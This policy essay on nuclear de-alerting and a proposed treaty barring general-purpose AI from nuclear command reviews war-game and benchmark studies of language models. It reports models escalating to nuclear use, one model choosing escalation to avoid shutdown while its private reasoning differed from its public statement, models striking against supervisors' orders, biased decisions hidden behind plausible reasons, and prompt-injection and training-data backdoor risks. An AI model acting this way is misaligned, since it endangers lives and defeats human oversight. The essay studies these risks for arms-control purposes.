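In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Deaile and Mauroni (2015) argue that forces on alert make war less likely because no enemy could hope to destroy them all. They calculated that an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy the 450 American missile silos and their control centres. If the silo missiles were off alert and submarine warheads were in storage, they wrote, a few weapons aimed at three bomber bases and two submarine bases could cripple the American force. They also distrust de-alerting because they see it as a step towards total disarmament, much as some abolitionists might distrust an AI rule because of where they think it would lead.

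Their numbers are a weaker argument against safing, which takes missiles off alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that an attacker would still have to target these missiles, since the United States could otherwise use them to retaliate. It also argues that if the United States gave up launch on warning entirely, it would have no reason to race to put the missiles back on alert in a crisis. Submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack.

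UNIDIR assessed the danger of a first strike with a hypothetical case in which two countries each have ten missiles in silos, and each missile carries ten warheads. One side attacks first, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each enemy missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to strike ten cities. UNIDIR concluded that even this small force would make a first strike unacceptably risky.

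This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a leader in a re-alerting race may believe that the enemy is about to strike anyway. A 60 per cent chance of disarming the enemy might then look better than being attacked first. Whether either side strikes first depends less on those odds than on whether its leader thinks war can still be avoided.

UNIDIR's calculation for real forces is more convincing. It estimated that if every American and Russian strategic weapon had been off alert in 2012, about 37 Russian and 88 American silo-based warheads would have survived a surprise attack. Using a Pentagon computer model, it found that 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. These figures are old, and retaliation would depend on someone surviving to order it, but a leader would still need extraordinary confidence to start a war expecting losses on that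 scale.

UNIDIR also points out that a race to ready weapons is already possible. The United States and Russia both plan to send more submarines to sea and ready more weapons in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's moves for preparation to attack. UNIDIR would prefer a race that takes three months to one that takes three hours, because leaders would have time to talk. That makes sense if each side can see what the other is doing. If one side could prepare secretly for most of the three months, the longer period would mainly help the side that cheated.

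### Checking missiles

The second official argument against de-alerting is also about verification. In 1999, Ted Warner, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that many de-alerting steps could not be verified, and that those that could be, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising in a crisis. Deaile and Mauroni say that no country will let inspectors into its launch centres or missile submarines.

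The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts part of this. It says a safety switch would be difficult to verify, but removing warheads or putting barriers over silos could be relatively easy to verify. Those steps take longer to reverse, however, so the less a country trusted the inspections, the more exposed it would feel.

UNIDIR proposed starting with only part of each force. The United States would remove the warheads from two-thirds of its silo missiles, and Russia would remove them from an older type of missile. Both would store the warheads at monitored sites. Based on 2012 figures, that would have left 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert. Both countries could have tested the inspections while keeping more than enough weapons to retaliate.

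Ending launch on warning would be even harder for a rival to check, because war plans are secret. But if an American president really couldn't order a launch on a false alarm, Russia would be safer whether or not it believed the policy had changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore wants the United States to end the practice without waiting for Russia.

### Changing both the postures and the software

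Relaxing alert postures would give officers more time to decide, which would make a ban on general-purpose AI easier to accept. Officers with two days to assess a warning could read the original reports themselves, so they would lose less by giving up a language model. If they kept the model, they could check its work properly, which would reduce some of the danger of using it.

Extra time wouldn't remove all of that danger. During a long conventional war, a model could mislead a leader for weeks about the enemy's intentions. Staff who had come to trust it might not use the extra time to check its assessments.

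De-alerting also depends on limiting some military uses of AI. It is safest when enough weapons can survive an attack, and the Union of Concerned Scientists assumed in 2016 that nobody could find American submarines at sea. AI-aided tracking could make that assumption false. A ban on general-purpose models wouldn't prevent this, because a narrow program trained on sonar recordings might be able to track the submarines.

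The two remedies could still compete for political attention. Brown and Lewis recall that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both promised as candidates to take missiles off high alert, but that their administrations decided against it or denied the problem existed. An AI rule that left missiles on high alert might be easier to agree on, and making it wait for de-alerting could delay it for decades. Governments could sign the AI rule first and set a date in the same text for talks on ending launch on warning, which would make it harder to present the rule as a substitute for de-alerting.

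## How general-purpose AI behaves in nuclear decisions

The argument for excluding general-purpose AI depends on the claim that it is too unpredictable to inform a decision about nuclear war. This could mean that a model recommends using nuclear weapons more readily than an experienced officer would, or that it gives different advice when asked the same question twice. News reports have concentrated on the first problem, but the second matters more for a treaty, because a president can allow for consistently aggressive advice much more easily than for advice that keeps changing.

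Researchers have looked for both problems by having language models play national leaders in war games or choose among options in written crisis scenarios.

### The early war games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations in a simulated game (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The five included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2, according to Fujimoto and Benz (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a language model generated the consequences of each move. All five escalated early in the game to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were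 rare.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, and the humans and the models agreed on about half of them. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do.

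AI companies have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems behave. But the same problem has kept recurring in later research, where changing the method can alter the result as much as changing the model.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

In the best-known test, from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to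 a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

Payne reported that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, used in limited strikes and not all-out war. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the figure as 20 of the 21 games, counting any in which at least one side used such a weapon. The exception was apparently a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

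The share for each model was lower. The table shows how often each one reached a given level, as a percentage of its games.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 7 | 14 |

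Some reports describe these figures imprecisely. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) states that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly "in nearly all simulations", which overstates GPT-5.2's use of them. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, describes the 95 per cent as threats of nuclear strikes. That confusion is understandable, because Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games.

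The figure for tactical use may also be slightly too high. On Payne's scale, threatening to destroy cities ranks above using a tactical weapon, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would count as having crossed the tactical threshold. He mentions three occasions on which a model made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these occurred in three separate games and nobody fired in any of them, 17 of the 21 games would still include nuclear use.

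Accidents also complicate the count. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something up to three steps more extreme. A nuclear threat was one step below a tactical strike, so an accident could turn a threat into an attack. Two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

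The 95 per cent is a share of games, and each game contained about 31 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical threshold that were followed by another turn. The last turn of each game could add at most 42 more, two per game. Between about 4 and 11 per cent of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament were therefore at or above the threshold. If the choices were independent, a 7 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would produce at least one use in about 90 per cent of games.

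So the experiment doesn't show that a model would recommend using nuclear weapons 95 times out of 100. This is only partly reassuring, because a real crisis also involves many decisions, and a single nuclear strike would make it a nuclear war.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The prompt for one scenario stated that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could attack. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. But conceding would normally have lost a player more territory, so the scoring could explain much of this.

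His most useful result for nuclear command is that GPT-5.2 escalated more often when it faced a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with a fixed final turn. At the end of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and then ordered a limited nuclear strike.

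Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. The deadline also set when a player would lose, but didn't reduce the model's time to think. A president facing incoming missiles has both a deadline and little time to think. Still, testers who had tried GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

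### Asking the same question five times

Payne's tournament was too small to measure consistency well. A much larger test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, collecting 380,560 responses.

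In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The models almost never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

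These models are far less warlike than Payne's results suggest. But each question in the benchmark stood alone, with no opponent, no earlier betrayals and no score to compete for. Jensen and colleagues therefore came closer to testing the first advice a model gives in a crisis than its behavior after fifteen rounds.

The consistency results are more worrying. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some differences were minor, such as switching between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24 per cent of the prompts, the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent. An officer who asked DeepSeek one of those questions could, by chance, have been advised either for or against making a nuclear threat.

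The researchers deliberately introduced part of this variation by shuffling the answer options each time and running the models at a setting that allows random variation. The order of the options probably mattered little in the escalation scenarios, because the models chose the option in each of the five positions close to a fifth of the time.

It is also unclear how consistent a good adviser should be. The scenarios were meant to be hard, and two experts might disagree about them. Jensen and colleagues did not give the questions to humans, so they could not compare the models with experienced officials. But when two experts disagree, a president can hear both arguments. If a model's answer changes from run to run, a president who asks it once gets only one answer and has no sign that the other was almost as likely.

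Consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, giving the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from knowledge of the countries' doctrines or from prejudice about the countries.

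### Why the results differ

A war game's result depends heavily on what the players are trying to achieve. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. At first, the players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

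League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause escalation more than any tendency in the models does. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that contains a lot about coercion and deterrence but little about how crises calm down. League and Dawson ran each version of the game only a few times, which is too few to tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the objective may not be the only reason their results differed from Payne's.

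If objectives are the cause, a military could reduce the risk by changing what it asks a model to do, whereas if the training data is the cause, it would have to change the model. But a government in a real crisis always has objectives, and its staff would have to give them to the model. A game without objectives may therefore understate the risk from a real adviser, just as Payne's scoring may overstate it.

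Prompt wording has smaller but less predictable effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats or use for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but not for the others. They also cite Shrivastava and others, who found that rewording a military crisis changed the models' decisions, and Touchent, who found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An allied headquarters that works in several languages should get the same advice regardless of the wording or language used.

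The assigned role matters too, because Payne told whichever model led State Beta that its leader was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. When Gemini later described its unpredictability as a useful reputation, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne argues that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. The role is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the models, but it could still have made all of them more aggressive.

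In a long game, models also respond to earlier turns. Payne showed each player the opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and showed major deceptions for longer. GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, so its opponents came to discount its threats. In one game, Gemini predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would stay with conventional weapons, just before GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. A test made up of separate, single questions would miss this kind of mistake. But Payne didn't run the same games without the record of earlier turns, so the size of its effect is unknown.

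The last source of variation is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference of one word can lead to a different conclusion. Engineers can reduce this randomness, which would make repeated answers to an identical prompt more alike, but changing the prompt's wording could still change the answer. A model that assigned nearly equal probabilities to a threat and a protest would also give the same one every time, and the user wouldn't see that the other was almost as likely.

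### Newer models and the reasons they give

Newer models have succeeded Payne's three and the eight in the benchmark. The most recent test is much less rigorous. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), a post on his personal website, Samuel Fitoussi presented several crises to versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. He wrote the scenarios himself, and nobody has reviewed the results.

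One of the study's tests involved conventional weapons. An enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. When the scenario was a conflict between the two countries, it struck in 10 of 12 runs playing the United States and never playing China.

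The model's explanations never mentioned nationality. Its explanation as the United States was that the strike was proportionate, and its explanation as China was that the same strike would break the laws of war. An officer reading either explanation alone would have found a sensible moral argument and no sign of what had changed the answer. This undercuts the assumption, sometimes made by the treaty's critics, that humans can supervise a model by checking its reasons. The result may be specific to one model, since Fitoussi found a weaker effect in Claude Haiku 5.5 and none in Claude Opus 5.5. Because models in the same family can differ in this way, a military couldn't safely apply test results from one to another.

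A second scenario put an AI in charge of the response to a minor naval incident. All five models chose a diplomatic protest every time. Fitoussi then added to the scenario that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it chose to de-escalate again. Four of the models still chose the protest, with two exceptions by Kimi in 120 runs. Grok chose sanctions and mobilisation in 299 of 300 runs, even though this raised the risk of war. In its private reasoning, Grok usually mentioned staying in command, while in its public statement it talked about the danger of escalation by humans.

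No government would put that sentence in a real prompt, but the result shows that a model with a perfect record can behave completely differently when testers add one fact they hadn't thought to include.

Some evidence also suggests that models don't always obey direct orders in these settings. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2025 experiments by Xu and others with 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. In simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer. These models are old, and the strikes were fictional. But a pledge of human control assumes that software will stay within the authority people give it, and these results suggest that a written instruction can't guarantee that. This supports physical limits on what a model can reach, which both Kimball's firebreaks and the sketch treaty would require.

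### From player to adviser

Most of these experiments had language models play national leaders, whereas a deployed model would only advise a leader. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, makes a related distinction between AI that helps people decide and AI that plays the enemy in an exercise. A model that does well in one of these roles might do badly in another.

War games are most useful for finding ways a model can fail. If GPT-5.2 becomes far more aggressive before a deadline in even one well-documented set of games, military testers have good reason to check whether their own system does the same. The games can't show how often a deployed system would fail, because their designers chose the crises, scoring and pressure. Jensen and colleagues add that a working system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave differently from the plain models they tested.

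Payne had the models predict the opponent's next move each turn, a task close to an adviser's job. He counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the actual move on his scale, where 1,000 was all-out nuclear war. Claude's predictions were accurate 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. Large underestimates are more relevant, because a president relying on one would have been badly unprepared. In 6 to 11 per cent of predictions, depending on the model, the opponent's action was at least 200 points more extreme than forecast.

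The opponents in those games were also language models, so their moves may have been easier or harder to predict than a human leader's. Nobody asked human analysts to make the same predictions.

A bigger gap in the experiments is that no human received the models' advice. A slightly misleading summary that officers trust could do much more harm than a bad recommendation they routinely reject. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the models' tendencies change the decisions of people who use them.

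Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If the same is true of military staff, a short training course could make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

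The experiment's result may not hold for military staff, because the participants were members of the public and no one's life depended on their answers. The identification of an object is also easier to check than an assessment of an enemy's intentions. The experiment supports the general concern about automation bias, but it cannot show how often a trained officer would miss an omission in a machine-written warning brief.

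### The case for the models

The strongest argument in the models' favour is that the experiments lack a fair human comparison. League and Dawson point out that war games push human players towards action more than real life does. Payne didn't have people play his 21 games, and they might also have escalated under a rule that rewarded the more extreme move and a prompt that demanded decisive nuclear action.

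The one direct comparison here between language models and human experts is a study by Lamparth and colleagues. They found that the models and experts agreed on about half of the possible actions, and that the differences depended on the choice of model and method. These results are less damning than Payne's description of the study, which says it found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

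Human players and models may still not be equivalent. Payne suggests that leaders have avoided nuclear war partly because they feared it, and a model may reproduce the language of deterrence without anything that works like fear. He also offers the less comforting explanation that leaders have had only about 80 years in which to break the taboo on nuclear use, and may not have come under enough pressure to do so.

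Supporters of integration can also argue that developers will fix these problems. Training does affect behaviour. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets even under a deadline. Payne thinks this may reflect training that rewarded it for avoiding harm, though he had no access to the training details. Four of the five newer models in Fitoussi's shutdown test almost always chose the peaceful option. A military could also write its own prompts, test them in advance and stop staff from changing them.

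But if a paragraph of instructions can make a model less aggressive, a paragraph of alarming intelligence might make it more aggressive, and a nuclear crisis would produce many alarming reports. Standardizing the prompts that staff write would not control what those reports contain.

Newer models don't necessarily behave differently from older ones. In an earlier experiment with nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and a colleague found that Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Claude flexible. Payne saw similar styles in a later generation of models in his nuclear games. Fitoussi's results suggest that other traits can appear in one new model but not in a closely related one. Either way, a military would have to repeat its tests after every update.

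### What would change each side's mind

More war games between language models probably won't settle this dispute. A better experiment would give trained officers a simulated missile warning and a brief. A language model would write the brief for half of them, and human staff would write it for the rest. Some briefs in both groups would leave out an important fact, such as that radar had not confirmed the attack. The researchers would count how often each group noticed the omission, recommended launching on a false alarm or dismissed a real attack.

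Supporters of exclusion should reconsider if officers using the model did at least as well as those without it, even when the researchers reworded the reports, swapped the countries or imposed a deadline. The result would have to hold for the complete system a military planned to install. It would be more convincing if independent testers got the same result after the developer updated the model.

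Supporters of integration should reconsider if the officers with the model overlooked more omissions, especially if they also felt more confident. They should also worry if current models still switched between nuclear and non-nuclear advice on identical questions at close to the benchmark rate. If human experts were much more consistent on the same questions, it would be hard to blame the variation on the difficulty of the scenarios.

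Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating prompts, shuffling the options and varying the country, but warns that passing such tests would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions. The experiment with officers would also cover only the warnings its designers thought of, and the failures that matter most in nuclear command may be too rare to appear in it.

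## What separates a bounded system from a general-purpose one

The case for exclusion assumes that engineers can test some programs far better than others, so a treaty needs a way to identify those programs. Under the sketch treaty's definition of a bounded system, a filter that rejects radar echoes below a set speed clearly qualifies, and a chatbot clearly doesn't. A language model with a single fixed instruction is harder to place, as is an ordinary image classifier whose developers started from a commercial model.

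Negotiators would have few existing standards to draw on. In *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) described a "clear and urgent need" for technical standards for AI in nuclear command.

### Seven possible criteria

The simplest criterion is that a bounded system has one stated task, but a state can describe a task as broadly or narrowly as it likes, and even "advise the president" is one task. In an example from *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025), a system looks very general if its purpose is "social media" and much less general if its purpose is "next-token prediction". The paper suggests counting the tasks that outside users can ask the system to perform. This criterion is better, but someone still has to decide when two tasks are different, a problem that *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*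 (2023) raised before the European Union had finished its AI law.

Requiring a closed set of inputs and outputs is harder to get around. The program may accept only data in a listed format, such as images from a named sensor, and return one of a few listed answers. This excludes almost every use of a language model, because free text is not a closed set. It also limits the kinds of error the program can make. A program that can answer only "missile", "space launch" or "other" can give the wrong label, but it can't invent a report or leave a fact out of a summary. If a developer hid a language model inside a program that received numbers and returned one of three labels, the criterion would not exclude it.

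Freezing a model's weights, the internal numbers it learns in training, after approval ensures that the crew uses the same model the engineers tested. Some narrow programs would fail a fixed-weights requirement, since Mishra and Reiner describe narrow AI as able to improve by learning from its tasks and surroundings. A frozen language model would pass, although its answers can still change with the documents it looks up or its record of earlier conversations. To prevent those changes, engineers would have to freeze the documents and the record too, which would make the model useless for reading new reports.

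A ban on calling tools or writing code would exclude agents, which carry out a series of steps by operating other software. It would stop a model from altering a database or sending a message by itself. But it would allow a model that only writes the president's brief, one of the uses that most worry supporters of exclusion.

Another option is to exclude any program descended from a broadly trained model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It argues that a general-purpose model remains one even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) for a single prediction task, because it still relies on what it learned in its broad training. This option deals well with a language model that has a single fixed instruction, but descent can be hard to trace. In distillation, developers train a small model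 on a large model's answers. The small model copies some of the large model's behaviour but contains none of its weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation and similar techniques make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is easier to measure. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. But the Commission lists models that used ten times as much and are still not general-purpose, because they only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. It calls compute an "imperfect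 proxy". The threshold would also go out of date as developers learned to train capable models with less compute.

The last criterion is that engineers can prove how the program behaves or test it on every possible input. This comes closest to the treaty's purpose, but it is extremely strict. A computer can check all billion combinations of a program with three inputs that can each take 1,000 values. With ten such inputs there are 10³⁰ combinations, which would take about 30 trillion years to check at a billion a second. Engineers can sometimes prove a property of a rule-based program instead, for example that it never reports an attack on evidence from only one sensor. They can prove few such properties of a large neural network. Strictly applied, the criterion would leave only simple software in the strategic core and exclude most trained classifiers, including those that might reduce false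 alarms.

### What a clean test record shows

If states want to keep trained classifiers, they have to rely on samples. Suppose engineers run a program through n independent trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

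A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one. Even one in a million is not especially low for a warning system, because a program that examined 1,000 tracks a day could make a mistake every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. Saltini and Pan's figure of 30 million years of accident-free operation follows from the same formula.

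Running three million trials on a classifier takes about five weeks at one trial per second. The same number of trials on a language model that writes briefs would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of work for one person, if someone had to read each answer and spent five minutes on it. The testers would have to start again after each update.

The formula also requires the trials to resemble the conditions in which the program will be used. Nobody knows how to ensure this for open-ended input. Testers could write three million imaginary intelligence reports, but the result would apply only to that mixture of reports, and a real war would produce others. As in the war games, a model can do well on one set of prompts and behave quite differently on another.

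Engineers know a good deal about what makes one real infrared image differ from another, such as engine heat, the angle of the sun, cloud and sensor noise, and they can vary each of these in a test. They have no such list for what an intelligence report might contain. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of system, because even a small infrared image has far more possible versions than a short message. An image 64 pixels square with 256 levels of brightness has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions, while a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰.

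Engineers also know the right answer for a recording of a space launch, but experts may disagree about what belongs in a brief. Wang and colleagues explain that when the task and the range of inputs are defined, evaluators can test against a clear target, cover the intended use and reproduce one another's results. Evaluators usually test general-purpose models on broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores often predict performance on a real task poorly.

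Even for a narrow classifier, the evidence has a serious gap because there are no recordings of a real attack. Engineers can estimate how often the classifier raises a false alarm by running it on years of ordinary sensor data. To estimate how often it would miss an attack, they have only test launches and simulations. If it detected 1,000 test launches out of 1,000, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for launches like those. A real attack might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming. Three million simulated launches would not fill the gap, because a simulator with the wrong brightness for an enemy's engine would repeat that error in every trial.

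*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) says that the shortage of data from past nuclear crises pushes developers towards large language models. These models have learned from a great deal of writing about nuclear war, but their training data contains no more real attacks than the classifier's.

### Definitions already in use

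The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how much generality is significant, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it used a compute threshold instead. Its *General FAQ* says the threshold is "not an absolute rule", since a model on either side of it may be an exception.

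This vagueness is tolerable in the EU because the Commission can examine a disputed model and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the act means. Two nuclear rivals would have no comparable authority to settle their disputes. The act also doesn't cover systems that serve only military purposes, so European governments have no experience of applying its definition to a warning centre.

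Other countries' laws are less helpful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a definition of general-purpose AI in only five of 20 binding instruments. Most of the definitions it collected describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and few describe the generality that distinguishes it from narrow AI. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but South Korea has a higher threshold, so some models meet only the EU's.

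Mishra and Reiner, specialists in nuclear command, wrote their paper partly to clarify what counts as "novel" AI in nuclear decision-making. They contrast narrow AI with "more flexible, generalized, and agentic tools" that can plan, reason and carry out complex work. This resembles the sketch treaty's distinction, but they class natural language processing as narrow, including programs that search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. Such a program has to accept open-ended text, so it could be narrow in their sense and still be illegal under the treaty.

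The European Leadership Network distinguishes sharply between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A treaty that banned all deep learning would be easier to apply, because an engineer with access to a program can usually tell whether it contains such a network. It would also ban specialised classifiers that have a clearly defined task and years of test data.

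Wang and colleagues object to this approach because the same model can write a children's story or assess a job applicant. They think governments should regulate what people use AI for and rely only sparingly on technical features such as compute. The exclusion treaty partly meets their objection, since it would apply only in the strategic core. But their argument still applies to uses within that core. If states don't want software drafting strike options, they can ban that use directly, as Kimball proposes for targeting, regardless of the type of software.

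Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. This seems the most promising approach, because two governments could agree, without first settling what "general-purpose" means, that a warning program must not accept free text, change after approval or operate other software.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the seven criteria to three programs that a military might plausibly want.

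| Criterion | Missile-track classifier fine-tuned from a broad vision model | Language model confined to translating messages | Bounded program written by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated task | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Closed inputs and outputs | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| Fixed weights | Meets it if frozen | Meets it if frozen | Has no weights |
| No tools or code | Meets it | Meets it if isolated | Meets it |
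| No descent from a broad model | Fails | Fails | Meets it, as it contains no part of the model |
| Compute below a threshold | Depends on the vision model | Probably fails | Needed no training |
| Proved or exhaustively tested | Fails | Fails | Meets it if simple enough |

Developers build the classifier by taking a model trained on millions of ordinary photographs and training it further on infrared recordings of launches. The model already recognises shapes and edges, so it needs fewer examples of missiles, which helps when examples are scarce. The Commission's rule of thumb wouldn't cover the classifier, because it produces labels and not language or pictures. Wang and colleagues' reading probably would cover it, and so would Article 2 of the sketch, which bans any system built on a general-purpose model.

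The sketch is probably too strict here. The finished classifier takes images from one sensor and returns one of a few labels, so engineers can test it as thoroughly as one they trained from scratch. The remaining danger is that someone could have tampered with the original model's training data so that a particular pattern in an image produced the wrong label, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that pattern. A reasonable compromise would allow the classifier if the state had removed every function except labelling and had either trained the original model itself or known what data went into it.

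The translator looks more harmless but is harder to allow. Its instructions limit it to one task, but the intercepted messages it translates can contain anything, including a sentence an adversary wrote to make the model ignore those instructions. A model trained only on pairs of translated sentences would be less exposed to this trick, but it would not be bounded either, because it could still drop a "not" or turn "may" into "will".

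An officer who knows both languages can check a translation against the original, so the model could work outside the core under the checking rule in Article 4. A simpler solution for urgent messages between governments would be for the two sides to agree in advance on a few hundred standard sentences with blanks for times, places and numbers. A lookup table could translate those, and engineers could check every entry. A state that still wanted a language model for this job inside the core would have to ask for an exception under Article 6.

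In the third case, a general-purpose model writes a program, such as one that compares a missile's speed and altitude with fixed limits, and then has no further role. Article 3 of the sketch would allow the program. This seems right, because engineers can read and test the code like any other. Wang and colleagues note that AI coding assistance can introduce security vulnerabilities, though human programmers also make mistakes that reviewers overlook. The main new danger is that the same model writes both the program and its tests, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. People should therefore write the specification and the most important tests themselves, and the program should be short enough for them to read in full.

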